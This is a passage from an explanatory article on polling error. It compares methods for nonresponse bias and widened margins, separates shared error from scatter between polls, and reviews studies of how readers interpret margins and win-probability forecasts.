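Pennsylvania points to a general weakness in the measure. If respondents and nonrespondents have the same average score and the same spread of scores, it finds no bias at any value of φ. Morris ran into this when he applied the method to the Wisconsin primary. With State Navigate's own targets, which the sample already matched, Hong's estimated share stayed at about 49 percent for every value of φ, though she got 39.3 percent of the vote. With targets from the voter file plus ideology and income, the estimate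 at φ = 0 was already close to her result. Morris adds that the method can't distinguish people who wouldn't answer from people who changed their minds after the poll.

Other researchers try to estimate the correlation between how people answer and whether they respond, instead of assuming it. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, uses respondents' own ratings of the interview to rank them by willingness to cooperate, then extrapolates from the most reluctant respondents to the people who refused. In the 2024 American National Election Study, the estimated correlation ranged from about zero to 0.5. The method assumes that reluctant respondents resemble nonrespondents, which is easier to believe in a study where a third of people answered than in a poll where one in a hundred did.

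### Scatter or shared error

These methods respond to different parts of the error, as the results for the imaginary poll show.

| Method | Result for A | Scatter between polls | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled margin | 50 ± 6.9 | on average, near this sample size | on average, near this sample size |
| Past Senate error added | 50 ± 7.0 | on average | on average |
| Nonresponse bounds, gap of up to 5 points | 50 ± 5.3 | the part from nonresponse | the part from nonresponse |
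| Range of weightings | 49.1 to 50.9 | the part from weighting | only if some weighting removes it |
| Andridge and West's measure, c = 0.8 | 45.1 to 46.8 | little | if it shows in respondents' traits |

A single widened margin can't serve every purpose, because shared error affects a poll's distance from the result but not its distance from other polls. If two Senate polls of 800 people each carried a doubled margin of 6.9 points, the usual formula would allow a gap of 9.8 points between them. Their actual scatter, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, implies a gap of no more than 7.8 points in 95 percent of cases. For an average of ten such polls, the same formula would cut the margin to 2.2 points, but shared error keeps the true margin near 5. Readers could do either calculation only if pollsters published the shared error and the scatter separately.

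### How readers take wider margins

A more accurate margin helps only if people use it. Participants in the second study by Kotak and Moore stayed overconfident even when they saw how often past polls had been right. Their article in *Behavioral Science & Policy* describes seven ways of presenting the same figure, including a bare 49 percent, the figure with a margin of 3 points, and a range of 46 to 52. Two versions added a warning that past polls had been right 35, 55 or 60 percent of the time, depending on how far away the election was.

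When polls were reported in the ordinary form, "49 percent, plus or minus 3", participants were significantly overconfident only about those taken a year before the election. For polls closer to the vote, they already discounted the result by roughly the right amount. Every version with an interval used the same one, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a wider margin. Participants also read the versions in the same order, with the warnings last, so their earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

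Expressing the error as a probability of winning also has drawbacks. In a survey experiment in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, 2021), such forecasts confused some potential voters and made the race seem less competitive than vote shares did. These forecasts also reduced voting in a game that simulated elections.

Firms also have reason not to be the first to publish a wider margin. Clinton asked in *Undark* who would want to be the first to report "plus or minus 30" while competitors reported 3. Charles Franklin, whose accurate margin for a lead had made his poll look unusually imprecise in *The Washington Post*, still prefers the ordinary margin because it is simpler and more transparent than its likely replacements. Jessica Hullman, who studies at Northwestern University how people read forecasts, says that readers are very good at suppressing uncertainty even when they see a probability.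 But she thinks they can get used to it, and that many have become better at reading polls and forecasts over the past decade.
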